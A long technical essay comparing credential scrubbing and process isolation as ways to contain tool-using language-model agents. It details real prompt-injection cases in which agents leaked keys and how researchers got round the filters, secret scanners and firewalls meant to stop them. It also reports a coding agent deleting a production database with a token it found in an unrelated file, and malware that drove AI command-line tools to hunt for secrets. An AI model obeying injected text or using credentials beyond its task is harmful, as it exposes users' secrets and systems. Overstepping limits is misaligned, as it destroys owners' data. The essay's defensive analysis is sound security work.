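# Process isolation versus credential scrubbing as containment for tool-using language models

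## What authority does a tool-using model hold, and how can it be taken away?

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, the harness, lets it call tools to run commands, read files or send requests to web services. Many of those services require proof of permission, usually a credential, which is a secret such as a password, an API key or an access token. Most services accept a credential from whoever sends it. An agent can therefore often reach secrets that it could misuse or leak, and engineers have two main ways of dealing with this. Credential scrubbing deletes the secrets from whatever the agent's tools can see but leaves the agent running in the same environment. Process isolation puts the agent behind a boundary enforced by the operating system, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or separate hardware.

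An open-source project might use an agent to sort its bug reports. Whenever someone files a report, the code-hosting service starts a continuous integration (CI) runner, a temporary machine for the project's automated jobs. The agent reads the report, looks through the code, adds a label and posts a reply. The machine holds three credentials. The harness uses a model API key to reach the language model, and the job uses a repository token to write labels and comments. The third credential is a package-publishing key, which lets whoever holds it ship a new version of the software to every user. It is there only because the project builds its releases on the same automation. Real projects have come close to this arrangement. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository for Cline, a coding assistant, passed each new issue to Anthropic's model Claude, which had a broad set of tools. The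 researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use this setup to steal the repository's tokens.

### From a tool call to a running process

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence behind a tool call. The harness sends the model a set of tool definitions. The model answers with a structured call, which is only text giving the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness then carries out the call and returns the result, which can influence the model's next call. If the tool is a command line, the harness asks the operating system to start a new process, which runs the command the model wrote. The model holds no permission of its own at any point in this loop, and whatever authority the command has comes from the harness.

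By default, a tool-using model holds nearly all the authority its harness has. On Linux, a process starts another by duplicating itself, and the copy then usually loads a new program. The Linux manual's *fork(2)* page describes the child process as an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of exceptions, most of them bookkeeping such as process numbers, timers and pending signals.

The child also inherits the environment, a list of "name=value" strings that programs read for their settings. CI systems often pass secrets to a job this way. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)* page, the child gets a copy of the list, so every command the agent runs receives whichever of the three keys are in it. Because the child's list is a copy, the harness can shorten it without changing its own, which is how scrubbing environment variables works.

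File access is inherited separately, through the user and group numbers that each process carries. The kernel checks these numbers when the process tries to open a file. The Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, which uses "credentials" to mean these numbers rather than secrets, confirms that a child process inherits them from its parent. A command can therefore read any file that the harness can read, including configuration files with saved logins. The child also inherits copies of its parent's open file descriptors, which are handles on files the parent has already opened. The child can keep using each handle unless the parent has marked it to close when a new program starts.

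A new process also normally inherits its parent's network access. Linux groups network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers into network namespaces, as described in the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*. According to Debian's manual, a new process shares its parent's namespace unless the parent requests a new one. A command that can read a secret can therefore usually send it over the network too, and needs no special privilege for either step.

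The machine around the harness is often just as permissive. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains how the company secures agents on its automation service, describes a single trust domain by default, where every process on the machine can see the agent tokens and other keys in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub considers this a feature for ordinary automation, where a script does the same thing each time and broad access makes scripts easy to combine. But an agent chooses its commands as it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

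### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Security researchers call permission that comes with a process in this way ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Their example is Unix file permissions. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request either succeeds or fails.

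A program must present an API key with each request, which distinguishes the key from ambient authority. That difference is smaller on a CI runner, where any child process can use its ambient authority to read the key, and many command-line programs automatically send a key they find in a well-known environment variable.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of a program misusing its authority on a user's behalf. About eleven years earlier, at the timesharing company Tymshare, users could run a shared compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own home directory. To allow this, the engineers gave it a "home files license", the right to write files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name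 of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler passed that name to the operating system, the system allowed the write because the compiler held the license, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy found that none of the obvious repairs worked. The compiler could reject output file names in its home directory, but someone with proper access might have good reason to send output there. It could reject only the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler declare, for each request, whether it was acting on its own authority or the user's. But some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. By then, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. Hardy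 attributed the fault to the compiler's drawing authority from two sources with "no way to keep them apart". His remedy was the capability, a token that both designates a file and grants access to it.

Nobody in this story stole a secret. The user never held the license and the compiler never disclosed it. Deleting every password on the machine would have left the billing file exactly as exposed, which is the first reason to doubt that scrubbing can be a complete answer for agents. *Delegation Without Trust* states the agent's version of the problem briefly: ["The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."]

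 The threat model in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has injected content steering such an agent toward an attacker's goal.

An agent's actions also involve more parties than the compiler's did. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. In the bug-sorting job, the maintainers set the task, a stranger wrote the report, the model picks the command and the harness holds the credentials, but the repository receives only a valid token with the request.

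### Injection and error

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that a model treats as an instruction although it comes from an outsider. It plays the same role for an agent as the name of the billing file did when the user typed it in. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The paper compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a website runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. A language model can't be given the same guarantee, because it receives instructions and data as one run of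 text and predicts what comes next.

Hardy's compiler at least had separate code for its two kinds of output, so an engineer could in principle give each a different authority. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. That is a judgement about how models work, and better training may keep making attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic designs its Claude models to resist injection, but its deployment guide still recommends further layers of defence. Even a low success rate leaves a risk when anyone on the internet can file bug reports as often as they like.

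An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its hosting provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent had found an API token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had made the token for adding and removing web domains. Crane, quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, says the company had no idea that the token could also be used to delete storage. A filter on environment variables would have missed this token because it was in a file.

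Containment therefore has to hold whether the model follows a hostile instruction or makes its own mistake. Anthropic's guide mentions both. GitHub goes further and assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels, and abuse the legitimate ones.

That assumption closely matches a problem that Lampson (1973) described half a century earlier in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data back to its owner. Access controls on the customer's other files do not prevent this, because the program can leak the data the customer gave it. It might write to a file that the owner reads later, or hide information in the bill for its services. It might also vary its use of the processor and disk so that another program can read a message from changes in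 the machine's speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. A program forbidden to call any other program would be safe, but Lampson judged the rule impractical, since even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The alternative is to list and block every channel, but Lampson doubted that a system of even moderate complexity allows "any rigorous way of identifying every channel". A customer who can tolerate some leakage may instead limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

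The bug-sorting agent's public reply can leak secrets, like the bill in Lampson's example. The agent must post replies to do its job, and GitHub warns that an agent under an attacker's influence can encode secrets in comments and issues. Blocking all network access except to the repository would leave that path open, so it is safer to keep secrets out of the agent's reach than to try to catch them in its output.

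### What each answer removes

Scrubbing and isolation both aim to reduce the model's authority. Scrubbing uses rules to identify secrets and remove them from what the child process inherits, but the command still runs as the same user on the same network. Isolation runs the agent or its commands in a sandbox, a restricted space that may be anything from a limited process to a separate machine. Files and network destinations outside the sandbox are out of reach even if nobody recognised them as sensitive, but a key placed inside it is not protected.

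The publishing key is an easy case because sorting bug reports never requires it. Either method can remove it without harming the work, but it would be better still for the maintainers never to supply it to this job. If they rely on scrubbing, they have to find every copy, because deleting the variable doesn't remove a second copy in a configuration file.

The model API key is harder to take away because the harness needs it for every step, though the commands never do. Scrubbing can remove it from each command's environment, but the harness still holds it on the same machine, often under the same user. GitHub lists the Linux /proc directory, which exposes information about running processes, among the places where a compromised agent can look for credentials. The effect of isolation depends on what runs inside the sandbox. If only the commands do, the harness can keep the key outside. If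 the whole agent does, the key has to be moved out separately. GitHub puts it in a proxy that forwards the agent's requests to the model.

Neither scrubbing nor isolation can take away all the authority the repository token grants, because the job requires using it. If scrubbing removes the token from the commands, they can no longer write labels or replies unless the harness keeps the token and offers a narrow tool for those two operations. Isolation can put the token in a service outside the sandbox so the agent cannot copy it, but the agent can still ask that service to act.

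David C passes on a simple rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can file a bug report, so the agent would have a stranger's privileges while reading one. It could not publish a package. On GitHub it normally could not add a label either, so applying the rule strictly would prevent the agent from doing its job. The maintainers have to grant the agent more privileges than the rule allows, then limit how it can use them. GitHub's design holds back the agent's writes until the agent has exited, then checks them against a list of permitted operations and a cap on their number, such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run.

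## How does credential scrubbing work?

A harness scrubs credentials when it starts a process for one of the model's tool calls. It copies its list of environment variables, deletes some entries from the copy and starts the process with what remains. The harness's own list, including the model key, stays intact. Any program the new process starts inherits the shortened list.

The harness has to scrub the environment of every kind of process it starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands, hooks (scripts that the user has attached to events in a session) and local servers that offer extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The scrubbing option described in Anthropic's *Environment variables* covers all of these. A harness can easily miss a process. Bernstein, a program that launches other coding agents, has a separate piece of code, an adapter, for each agent.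 Its *Environment variable isolation* reports that some adapters used to copy the whole environment. The developers fixed them and now have a test that fails if a new adapter starts an agent without filtering the environment.

### Which variables get through

The most common rule removes variables whose names suggest that they hold secrets. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has such a rule in its `shell_environment_policy` settings. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the user first chooses whether to start from the full environment, a core set of ordinary variables, or nothing. A filter can then remove every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, regardless of case. The user can also exclude other names, set fixed values, and list permitted names so that Codex drops everything else.

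Codex's defaults have become looser since May 2025. Before then, every command inherited the OpenAI key that Codex itself needed. OpenAI then introduced the policy with the core set as the baseline and the name filter switched on. In August, it changed the baseline to the full environment. In *feat*, the note attached to that change, Bolin (2025) called the stricter default "too clever" and pointed out that users could control the environment when they launched Codex. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still listed the name filter as on by default. By September, its Chinese edition, *示例配置*, listed it as off.

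Under the September defaults, a command receives every environment variable that Codex has. Codex's sandbox limits what the command can do with them by blocking outbound network access unless the user allows it. The change in defaults is easy to miss, and *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, a practitioner's guide by Vaughan, still describes the filter as on by default. Users who want the filter can turn it on explicitly by setting `ignore_default_excludes` to false.

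Claude Code's equivalent is also off by default. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1 removes Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials, any other variable that Claude Code recognises as a credential, and credentials in package registry URLs. Anthropic's description doesn't list the variable names that Claude Code recognises, so an operator can't tell from it whether a particular in-house variable would be removed. The `allowed_non_write_users` setting in Claude Code's GitHub integration lets people without write access trigger the agent, and scrubbing turns on automatically when a project's maintainers use it, as in the bug-sorting job.

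An allowlist works the other way round, by passing only the variables that someone has listed. Bernstein's rule is

passed = (base list ∪ this agent's extras) ∩ variables actually set.

Bernstein's base list has 35 environment variables, such as the search path for programs, the home folder, language settings and the user's Git identity. The extras are mostly keys for the model's service. A Claude Code agent gets `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, and a generic agent gets none. Bernstein drops everything else, so the agent won't receive a new secret the operator loads, even if its name looks nothing like a secret. Bernstein has no setting to turn the filter off, because its developers think the harm from switching it off by accident outweighs the convenience. Codex can also apply an allowlist, and the example in OpenAI's *Config basics* passes only `PATH` and `HOME`.

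Under the last rule, the user starts the whole agent from a clean environment, so the harness never receives the secrets. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for projects that use Claude Code on work such as unpublished security reports, does this with a small wrapper script that stops variables in the user's shell, such as cloud keys and GitHub tokens, from reaching Claude Code. This is stronger than filtering each command, because a command can't recover a variable from a harness that doesn't have it. The harness still needs to reach its model, though, so if the key isn't in the environment, it has to come from somewhere else, such as a saved login.

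Bernstein combines the last two rules because it applies its allowlist before the agent starts. It therefore has to let the model key through, and the agent's commands also inherit the key unless the agent does its own scrubbing. Bernstein's documentation suggests a test in which the agent prints its environment, and the expected output includes the model key.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes user-configured secrets available only while setup scripts install the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent begins work. A setup script that wrote a secret to a file could presumably still leave a copy behind.

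### Seven variables under three rules

The table below applies these rules to variables that the tools' documentation discusses. The name filter is Codex's, switched on, and it starts from the full environment with no other exclusions. The allowlist is the one Bernstein uses for Claude Code, and the clean start launches the whole agent with only `PATH` and `HOME` set.

| Variable | What it holds | Name filter | Allowlist | Clean start |
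|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Folders to search for programs | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` | Key to the model's service | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Access to a code repository | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `PGPASSWORD` | Database password | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Database address, often with a password in it | Kept | Removed | Removed |
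| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | Location of a program that signs with the user's SSH keys | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| `HTTPS_PROXY` | Address of a company's web proxy | Kept | Removed | Removed |

`PGPASSWORD` gets past the name filter because "password" isn't one of the three words the filter checks for. Adding it to the list would fix that. `DATABASE_URL` is harder to catch by name because the name contains no suspicious word. The password is in the variable's value, a connection address that usually has the form `service://user:password@machine/database`.

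One fix is to add such names by hand. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) lists `DATABASE_URL` and `REDIS_URL` as extra exclusions for this reason. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference*, which documents a tool for running agents and MCP servers in a sandbox, includes patterns for database addresses, connection strings and two database products. But someone has to anticipate each naming convention. According to the reference, Assay's patterns can miss a name such as `MY_API_KEY_V2` because the relevant pattern matches KEY only at the end. Codex's filter would catch it because it matches KEY anywhere in the name. For continuous integration and untrusted code, Assay recommends its strict mode, which uses an allowlist.

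Another fix is to check the values of variables. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, can redact a variable if its value looks like a private key, a certificate, a known type of API key or a URL that contains credentials, but the user has to turn redaction on in the settings. It also has a short list of names that it always treats as secret, including `DATABASE_URL` and `CONNECTION_STRING`. Checking values would catch a database password under almost any variable name, as long as the password is part of a URL. It would probably miss a bare password in a variable named after an in-house project, because neither the name nor the value shows that it is a secret.

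`SSH_AUTH_SOCK` contains the location of a socket, not a secret. Programs on the same machine can connect to this socket and use the user's SSH agent to prove the user's identity to a server. (An SSH agent is a helper program that holds login keys and is unrelated to language models.) A command that can reach the socket can use the keys without reading them, much as Hardy's user could overwrite the billing file without holding the license. Bernstein passes this variable so that language-model agents can fetch and push code, while Assay's default patterns remove it. The right choice depends on whether the language-model agent needs to push code, which can't be determined from the variable's name.

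The last row shows the main drawback of an allowlist. In a company where all web traffic goes through a proxy, an agent without `HTTPS_PROXY` may not be able to reach its model. Bernstein's developers list this as an open question, and for now users have to add the variable themselves.

### Credentials in files

Filtering the environment doesn't protect the many credentials stored in files. Codex, for example, saves its own login to a file in the user's home folder by default. A second form of scrubbing therefore blocks the agent from reading particular files. Anthropic's sample rules for Claude Code deny access to `.env` files, where developers often keep a project's settings and passwords, and to a folder named `secrets`.

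An agent can read a file with the harness's built-in reading tool or by running a command that opens the file, and a rule may cover only one of these. Apache Magpie's documentation explains that Claude Code's reading tool runs inside the harness, outside the sandbox, and is subject to the harness's permission rules. A command opens files through the operating system, so blocking it reliably requires a restriction that the operating system enforces. Magpie sets both permission rules and operating-system restrictions, so its credential scrubbing includes some process isolation.

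Turning on a sandbox does not automatically block these reads either. According to Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can by default still read the user's SSH folder and saved Amazon cloud credentials, and they inherit the full environment. The user has to deny access to those credentials in a separate setting.

Codex's sample configuration also has rules that deny reads of certain files, such as every `.env` file in the project. But Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's own users, reports that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer "regardless of your configuration". OpenAI has been revising these settings, so that finding may be out of date, but it is still a good reason to test a rule with a dummy file before relying on it.

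Rules about file names, like rules about variable names, protect only the places where people expect secrets to be. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, so a rule covering `.env` files and a `secrets` folder would have helped only if that file matched. An agent also has to read most of the project to do its work. Magpie's developers accept that if someone has committed a secret to the project, the reading tool will pass it to the model.

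### Redacting output

A third form of scrubbing searches a tool's output for secrets and replaces them before the text reaches the model, a log or a public comment. The program can look for exact copies of known secrets or for text in a recognisable format, such as the header of a private key. Searching for known secrets works whatever their format but requires a list of them. Format scanning can find unlisted secrets, but it misses a password that looks like an ordinary word.

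f5xc-salesdemos' *Secret Obfuscation* documents a coding tool that searches for known values. When a session starts, the tool collects secrets from a dedicated file and from environment variables with names like `*_KEY` or `*_PASSWORD`, as long as the value has at least eight characters. It replaces each secret with a fixed placeholder before sending any text to the model's provider. If the model then writes a tool call that contains the placeholder, the tool puts the real value back before running the call.

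Replacing a secret with a placeholder that the tool later fills in keeps the secret away from the provider and out of the model's text. The agent can still use the secret, however, so a model following an injected instruction could put the placeholder into a request to the wrong place, and the tool would fill in the real value.

The minimum length is there because replacing every copy of a very short value would garble ordinary text. goodspark (2023), in *Do not spam logs about skipped env var redactions*, describes running into this minimum on the automation service Buildkite after adding `*KEY*` to the list of names to redact. The pattern matched `BUILDKITE_SSH_KEYSCAN`, a setting whose value is only ever "true" or "false". Buildkite skips values shorter than six bytes, so it left the setting alone but filled the job logs with warnings about it. A real password shorter than the minimum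 would also have stayed in the logs.

Searching for exact copies of a secret misses altered ones, such as a copy that is encoded or split across two lines. A command with network access can also send a secret out directly, without it appearing in the output. Redaction is best suited to accidental leaks, such as a failing test that prints its whole configuration into a log.

### What the harness has to keep

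None of these measures can remove the model key, because the harness needs it at every step. The key can be temporary, however. Codex can run a helper program that fetches a token and, by default, refreshes it every five minutes. If each token expires soon after its replacement arrives, a stolen one is less useful. The harness must still hold a valid credential whenever it calls the model, unless a separate service adds the credential to its requests from outside, as GitHub's proxy does.

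Any credentials the harness keeps also need protection from the commands it runs. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff store Codex's logins in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords, instead of the default file. How well this protects the logins from a command depends on whether the operating system will release them to another program run by the same user. On Linux, Claude Code's scrubbing option also stops shell commands from reading the harness's environment through the `/proc` directory, by giving them a separate view of the machine's processes that leaves out the harness. As a side effect, the usual commands for listing and stopping processes don't work on anything outside that view.

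A credential that one tool needs can go to that tool alone. Codex passes variables to an MCP server by name, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. One way to build the narrow tool that the bug-sorting job needs is to give the repository token to a small MCP server and run the shell commands without it.

Scrubbing is easy to set up. It often takes one line of configuration and requires no new machine or change to the agent's tools. But it can remove something a tool needs. Vaughan describes programs that fail with an authentication error because Codex's filter has removed their token, with no message explaining the cause. Allowing that single variable by name, or supplying a test credential with limited permissions, is safer than turning the filter off.

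Vendors make modest claims for scrubbing. Anthropic describes its option as "reducing exposure" to attacks that try to extract secrets through shell commands. Bernstein's developers mainly want to keep database addresses and access keys out of prompts, web requests and commit messages. Scrubbing does that well for the secrets it recognises. If an agent prints its environment while debugging a failed build, the output won't include those keys. An agent following an attacker's instructions also loses access to them, but keeps its other permissions.

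## Why has scrubbing failed in practice?

Deleting a key from a command's environment protects the key only if the agent can't reach another copy. In 2026, security researchers disclosed two cases in which an agent leaked keys even though its scrubbing removed the variables it was meant to. One agent found the keys in another process, and the other read them with a tool that the scrubbing didn't cover.

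### The processes Copilot didn't filter

The researcher Aonan Guan published the first case, Comment and Control, on 15 April 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan had help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and that the attack worked against three agents that run on GitHub's automation service. An outsider puts instructions in a pull request title, an issue or a comment, which the agent reads in order to respond. If the agent follows the instructions, it collects the repository's keys and posts them on GitHub, where the outsider can read them.

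The attack works only against a job that both reads outsiders' text and holds secrets. According to *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), GitHub by default withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the project. Some repositories use triggers that supply the secrets anyway.

Two of the three products did not scrub credentials at all. Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in pull requests, passed its whole environment to the agent and put no limit on the agent's tools. In Guan's test, the agent published the model key and a repository token as one of its security findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues, posted its full model key in a public comment. Both products relied on the model's resistance to injection and the wording of their prompts.

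GitHub's Copilot agent, which takes an issue and writes a pull request to resolve it, had more protection, but Guan got past all three defenses GitHub had added. A filter removed sensitive variables from the environment of shell commands, a scanner checked code changes for secrets before the agent sent them, and a firewall restricted network connections.

Copilot's harness removed variables from the environment of only one process, the shell. The harness itself and a separate process running an MCP server still had the full list. All three processes were on the same machine, and the operating system let a shell command read the environments of the other two. Guan recovered four credentials from the MCP server, including two GitHub tokens and a token for Copilot's service.

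The scanner recognised GitHub tokens by their first few characters, so it missed an encoded copy. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub because the agent sends its code there, and the encoded secrets left the machine in an ordinary pull request. OCDevel warns of a similar weakness in Claude Code's sandbox in its notes for a podcast episode on the product. The sandbox's network proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a user who allows a destination as broad as GitHub also lets the agent send secrets there.

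The attack on Copilot required a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. But the attacker's instructions were in text that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its product critical, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. It told Guan that the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the program that Guan had used to inspect processes and added security advice to the documentation. Guan later told SecurityWeek that Google had added instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that Gemini receives at the start of each job.

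GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the issue was known and posed no significant security risk, and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with the filter's own code, recovered from the published Copilot program, as proof that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then reopened the report, paid a $500 reward and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". It said it was exploring ways to restrict process inspection further.

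GitHub's description is fair. The filter removed the variables on its list, and a longer list would not have protected the originals, because the harness needs them.

Other programs on the machine can hold secrets too. Grith, a security vendor, traced Claude Code on a Linux machine and saw it try to read the environments of 752 processes. It succeeded with 256, which was every process belonging to the current user. Grith's explanation is that Claude Code was collecting settings from the user's shell, but that seems doubtful because a program already gets a copy of those settings when the shell starts it. A command with the same access could find a key that the user had set in another terminal window for unrelated work.

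Moving the bug-sorting job's repository token into a small MCP server is therefore not enough, because Copilot's credentials leaked from an MCP server. The processes also need a barrier between them, such as a separate user account for the server.

### The file reader outside Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic had added a barrier of this kind to Claude Code six days before Guan's post. The *Changelog* records that version 2.1.98, released on 9 April, put subprocesses in their own process-ID namespace on Linux whenever scrubbing is on. The namespace gives shell commands a separate view of the machine's processes that hides the harness from them. The entry gives no reason for the change.

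Microsoft then found a leak that didn't involve a shell command. Its researchers tested Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code on a CI runner to handle issues and pull requests, much like the bug-sorting job. They allowed people without write access to trigger the agent, a setting that turned scrubbing on automatically. Shell commands ran in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing program, and had no credentials in their environment.

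The file-reading tool, however, was part of the harness. When the model called it, the harness opened the file itself, so there was no new process to scrub or sandbox. The tool could therefore read the harness's own environment file in `/proc` and return the model key, and potentially other credentials on the runner.

Two more defences could have stopped the key from leaking. The model is likely to refuse to print something that looks like a credential, and GitHub masks secrets in known formats. Microsoft's injected text defeated both by getting the model to alter the key before printing it. The key could then leak through a web request, a comment or a public log, depending on how the maintainers had set up the job.

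The flaw was hard to find from the outside. Microsoft first gave a frontier model access to the test machine, but an hour of automated analysis produced nothing useful. The researchers found the leak after they gave the model the product's code and directed its work themselves. But the design behind the leak is publicly known, and it is why Apache Magpie has separate rules for the reading tool.

Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128, by stopping the reading tool from opening several files in `/proc`. The release notes for that version don't mention the fix. A maintainer who stayed on an older version would have had no obvious reason to update until Microsoft published its account in June.

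Scrubbing therefore has to cover every way a tool can reach a secret, and it has to do so for tools that developers add later too. A test like the one Bernstein runs on new adapters wouldn't have caught Claude Code's file reader, because that test checks what a new process inherits and the file reader ran without starting one.

### Credentials on disk

Scrubbing the environment protects credentials in files even less. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about four million downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A script in these versions ran as soon as someone installed the package. It searched the machine for credentials and posted them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

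Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, calls this attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools. The script looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and asked for a list of files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. According to Docker, the agent searched for the data and the malware stole it. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) found that this worked in hundreds of cases, although the AI providers' safeguards sometimes stopped it.

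Wiz found over a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the stolen data, along with dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials and about twenty thousand other files. GitHub disabled the public repositories after roughly eight hours, but by then other people could have copied the tokens. An attacker used some of them to make public more than 5,500 private repositories belonging to over 400 users and organisations.

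Scrubbing the agents' environment would have made little difference because the malware targeted files. Each agent ran with the developer's permissions, so the agent could search the developer's home folder. The script could also search that folder without an agent.

Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, argues that the same search would find nothing inside it because the agent there can see only the project folder. That is true if the developer installs the package inside the sandbox. If the developer installs it directly on the computer, the script runs outside the sandbox with the same access as before. In either case, the script can read a `.env` file in the project folder.

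A mistake in Nx's automation let the attacker publish the malicious versions. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' account. On 21 August, they added an automatic check of pull request titles, with a flaw that let text in a title run as a command. They learned of the flaw the next day, but didn't see how it could expose any secrets, because the check had no access to the token for publishing on npm.

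The check did have a repository token with write access. The maintainers believe the attacker used it to start an altered version of the project's publishing job, which sent the npm token to the attacker. Like Hardy's compiler, the check misused authority it legitimately held. Keeping the npm token out of the check didn't help, because the check could start a job that had it.

The maintainers had removed the faulty check from the main branch on 22 August, but copies survived in older branches, and two days later the attacker apparently used one of them. After the attack, the maintainers updated the old branches, replaced their credentials, and began requiring a team member's approval before automation runs on an outsider's pull request. They also switched to a system in which npm accepts releases from a particular workflow, so the project no longer needs a publishing token.

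### Agents that read secrets by accident

An agent can also expose secrets while doing what its user asked. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The article also reports that an assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for an HR system.

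Scrubbing could have prevented the first leak, as long as the filter recognised the variables that held the passwords. It would have had no effect on the configuration files.

Checking environment variables is a reasonable step when a configuration file is missing, since programs often accept the same settings from either place, and a human programmer might do the same. But the tool's output, including any passwords, normally goes to the company that runs the model. It also becomes part of the text the model works from, so the model may later copy a password into a comment or a commit.

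Kevin Roleke tried to measure how often agents read secrets in this way. He put realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, sent to their model providers. The first task was to look around a project and help set it up. Every agent sent at least one of the planted secrets in every project and on every run. Keeping the projects in containers made no difference because the secrets were inside the containers too.

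Roleke found that the secrets reached the model provider, not that they became public. The task also led the agents straight to the configuration files, as Roleke acknowledges, so a narrower task might expose less. Still, setting up a project is a common task for a coding agent.

Docker cites a related figure from GitGuardian, a company that looks for secrets in public code. In 2025, AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub code as a whole. Docker attributes this to agents opening a `.env` file to learn a key's name, after which its real value ends up in a test or a generated settings file. This is plausible, but the people and projects that use agents may also differ in other ways that affect the leak rate.

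A harness can also create new copies of secrets. Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" option saves the user's approvals in a settings file, and a saved command may contain a password. Some developers have published these files along with their code. Smith (2026) reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), 1,122 secrets were in local settings files. Others were in shared settings, saved chats and the repositories' histories. Deleting a file from the current version of a project leaves it in the history, so developers have to replace any credential they published this way.

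### Were these fixable bugs?

Someone defending scrubbing could say these were ordinary bugs that vendors can fix. Anthropic took six days to fix the one Microsoft reported. Two of the products in Guan's disclosure didn't scrub at all, so they are weak evidence of how well scrubbing works. Early gaps are also a poor reason to give up a measure that takes one line of configuration.

Scrubbing has failed partly because several of the fixes only added another filter. Anthropic's fix to Claude Code Security Review blocked a single program, and Guan points out that an agent can get the same information in other ways. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with a different payload, but hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix. The change to the file reader in version 2.1.128 is also a filter, and it protects the key as long as Anthropic's list includes every file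 that reveals the harness's secrets. Google's extra instructions are weaker than a filter because they work only if the model obeys them, and the agent still has all its tools.

Filters on commands are especially hard to get right because a shell can run the same program in many ways. On 9 April 2026, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let a disguised command run without the user's approval. Eight days later, it changed its deny rules to also apply when certain other programs launch a forbidden command. Both fixes were worthwhile, but each covered only particular ways of writing a command.

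The process-ID namespace in version 2.1.98 is a real process boundary. It works without a list of secrets or dangerous programs, because a command inside the namespace can't see the harness. Microsoft notes that a boundary would have solved its case too. If the file reader had run in the same sandbox as shell commands, the model key wouldn't have been in its environment. Anthropic instead left the reader in the harness and restricted which files it could open. This was presumably quicker than moving the reader into a separate process, but the reader still shares a process with the key.

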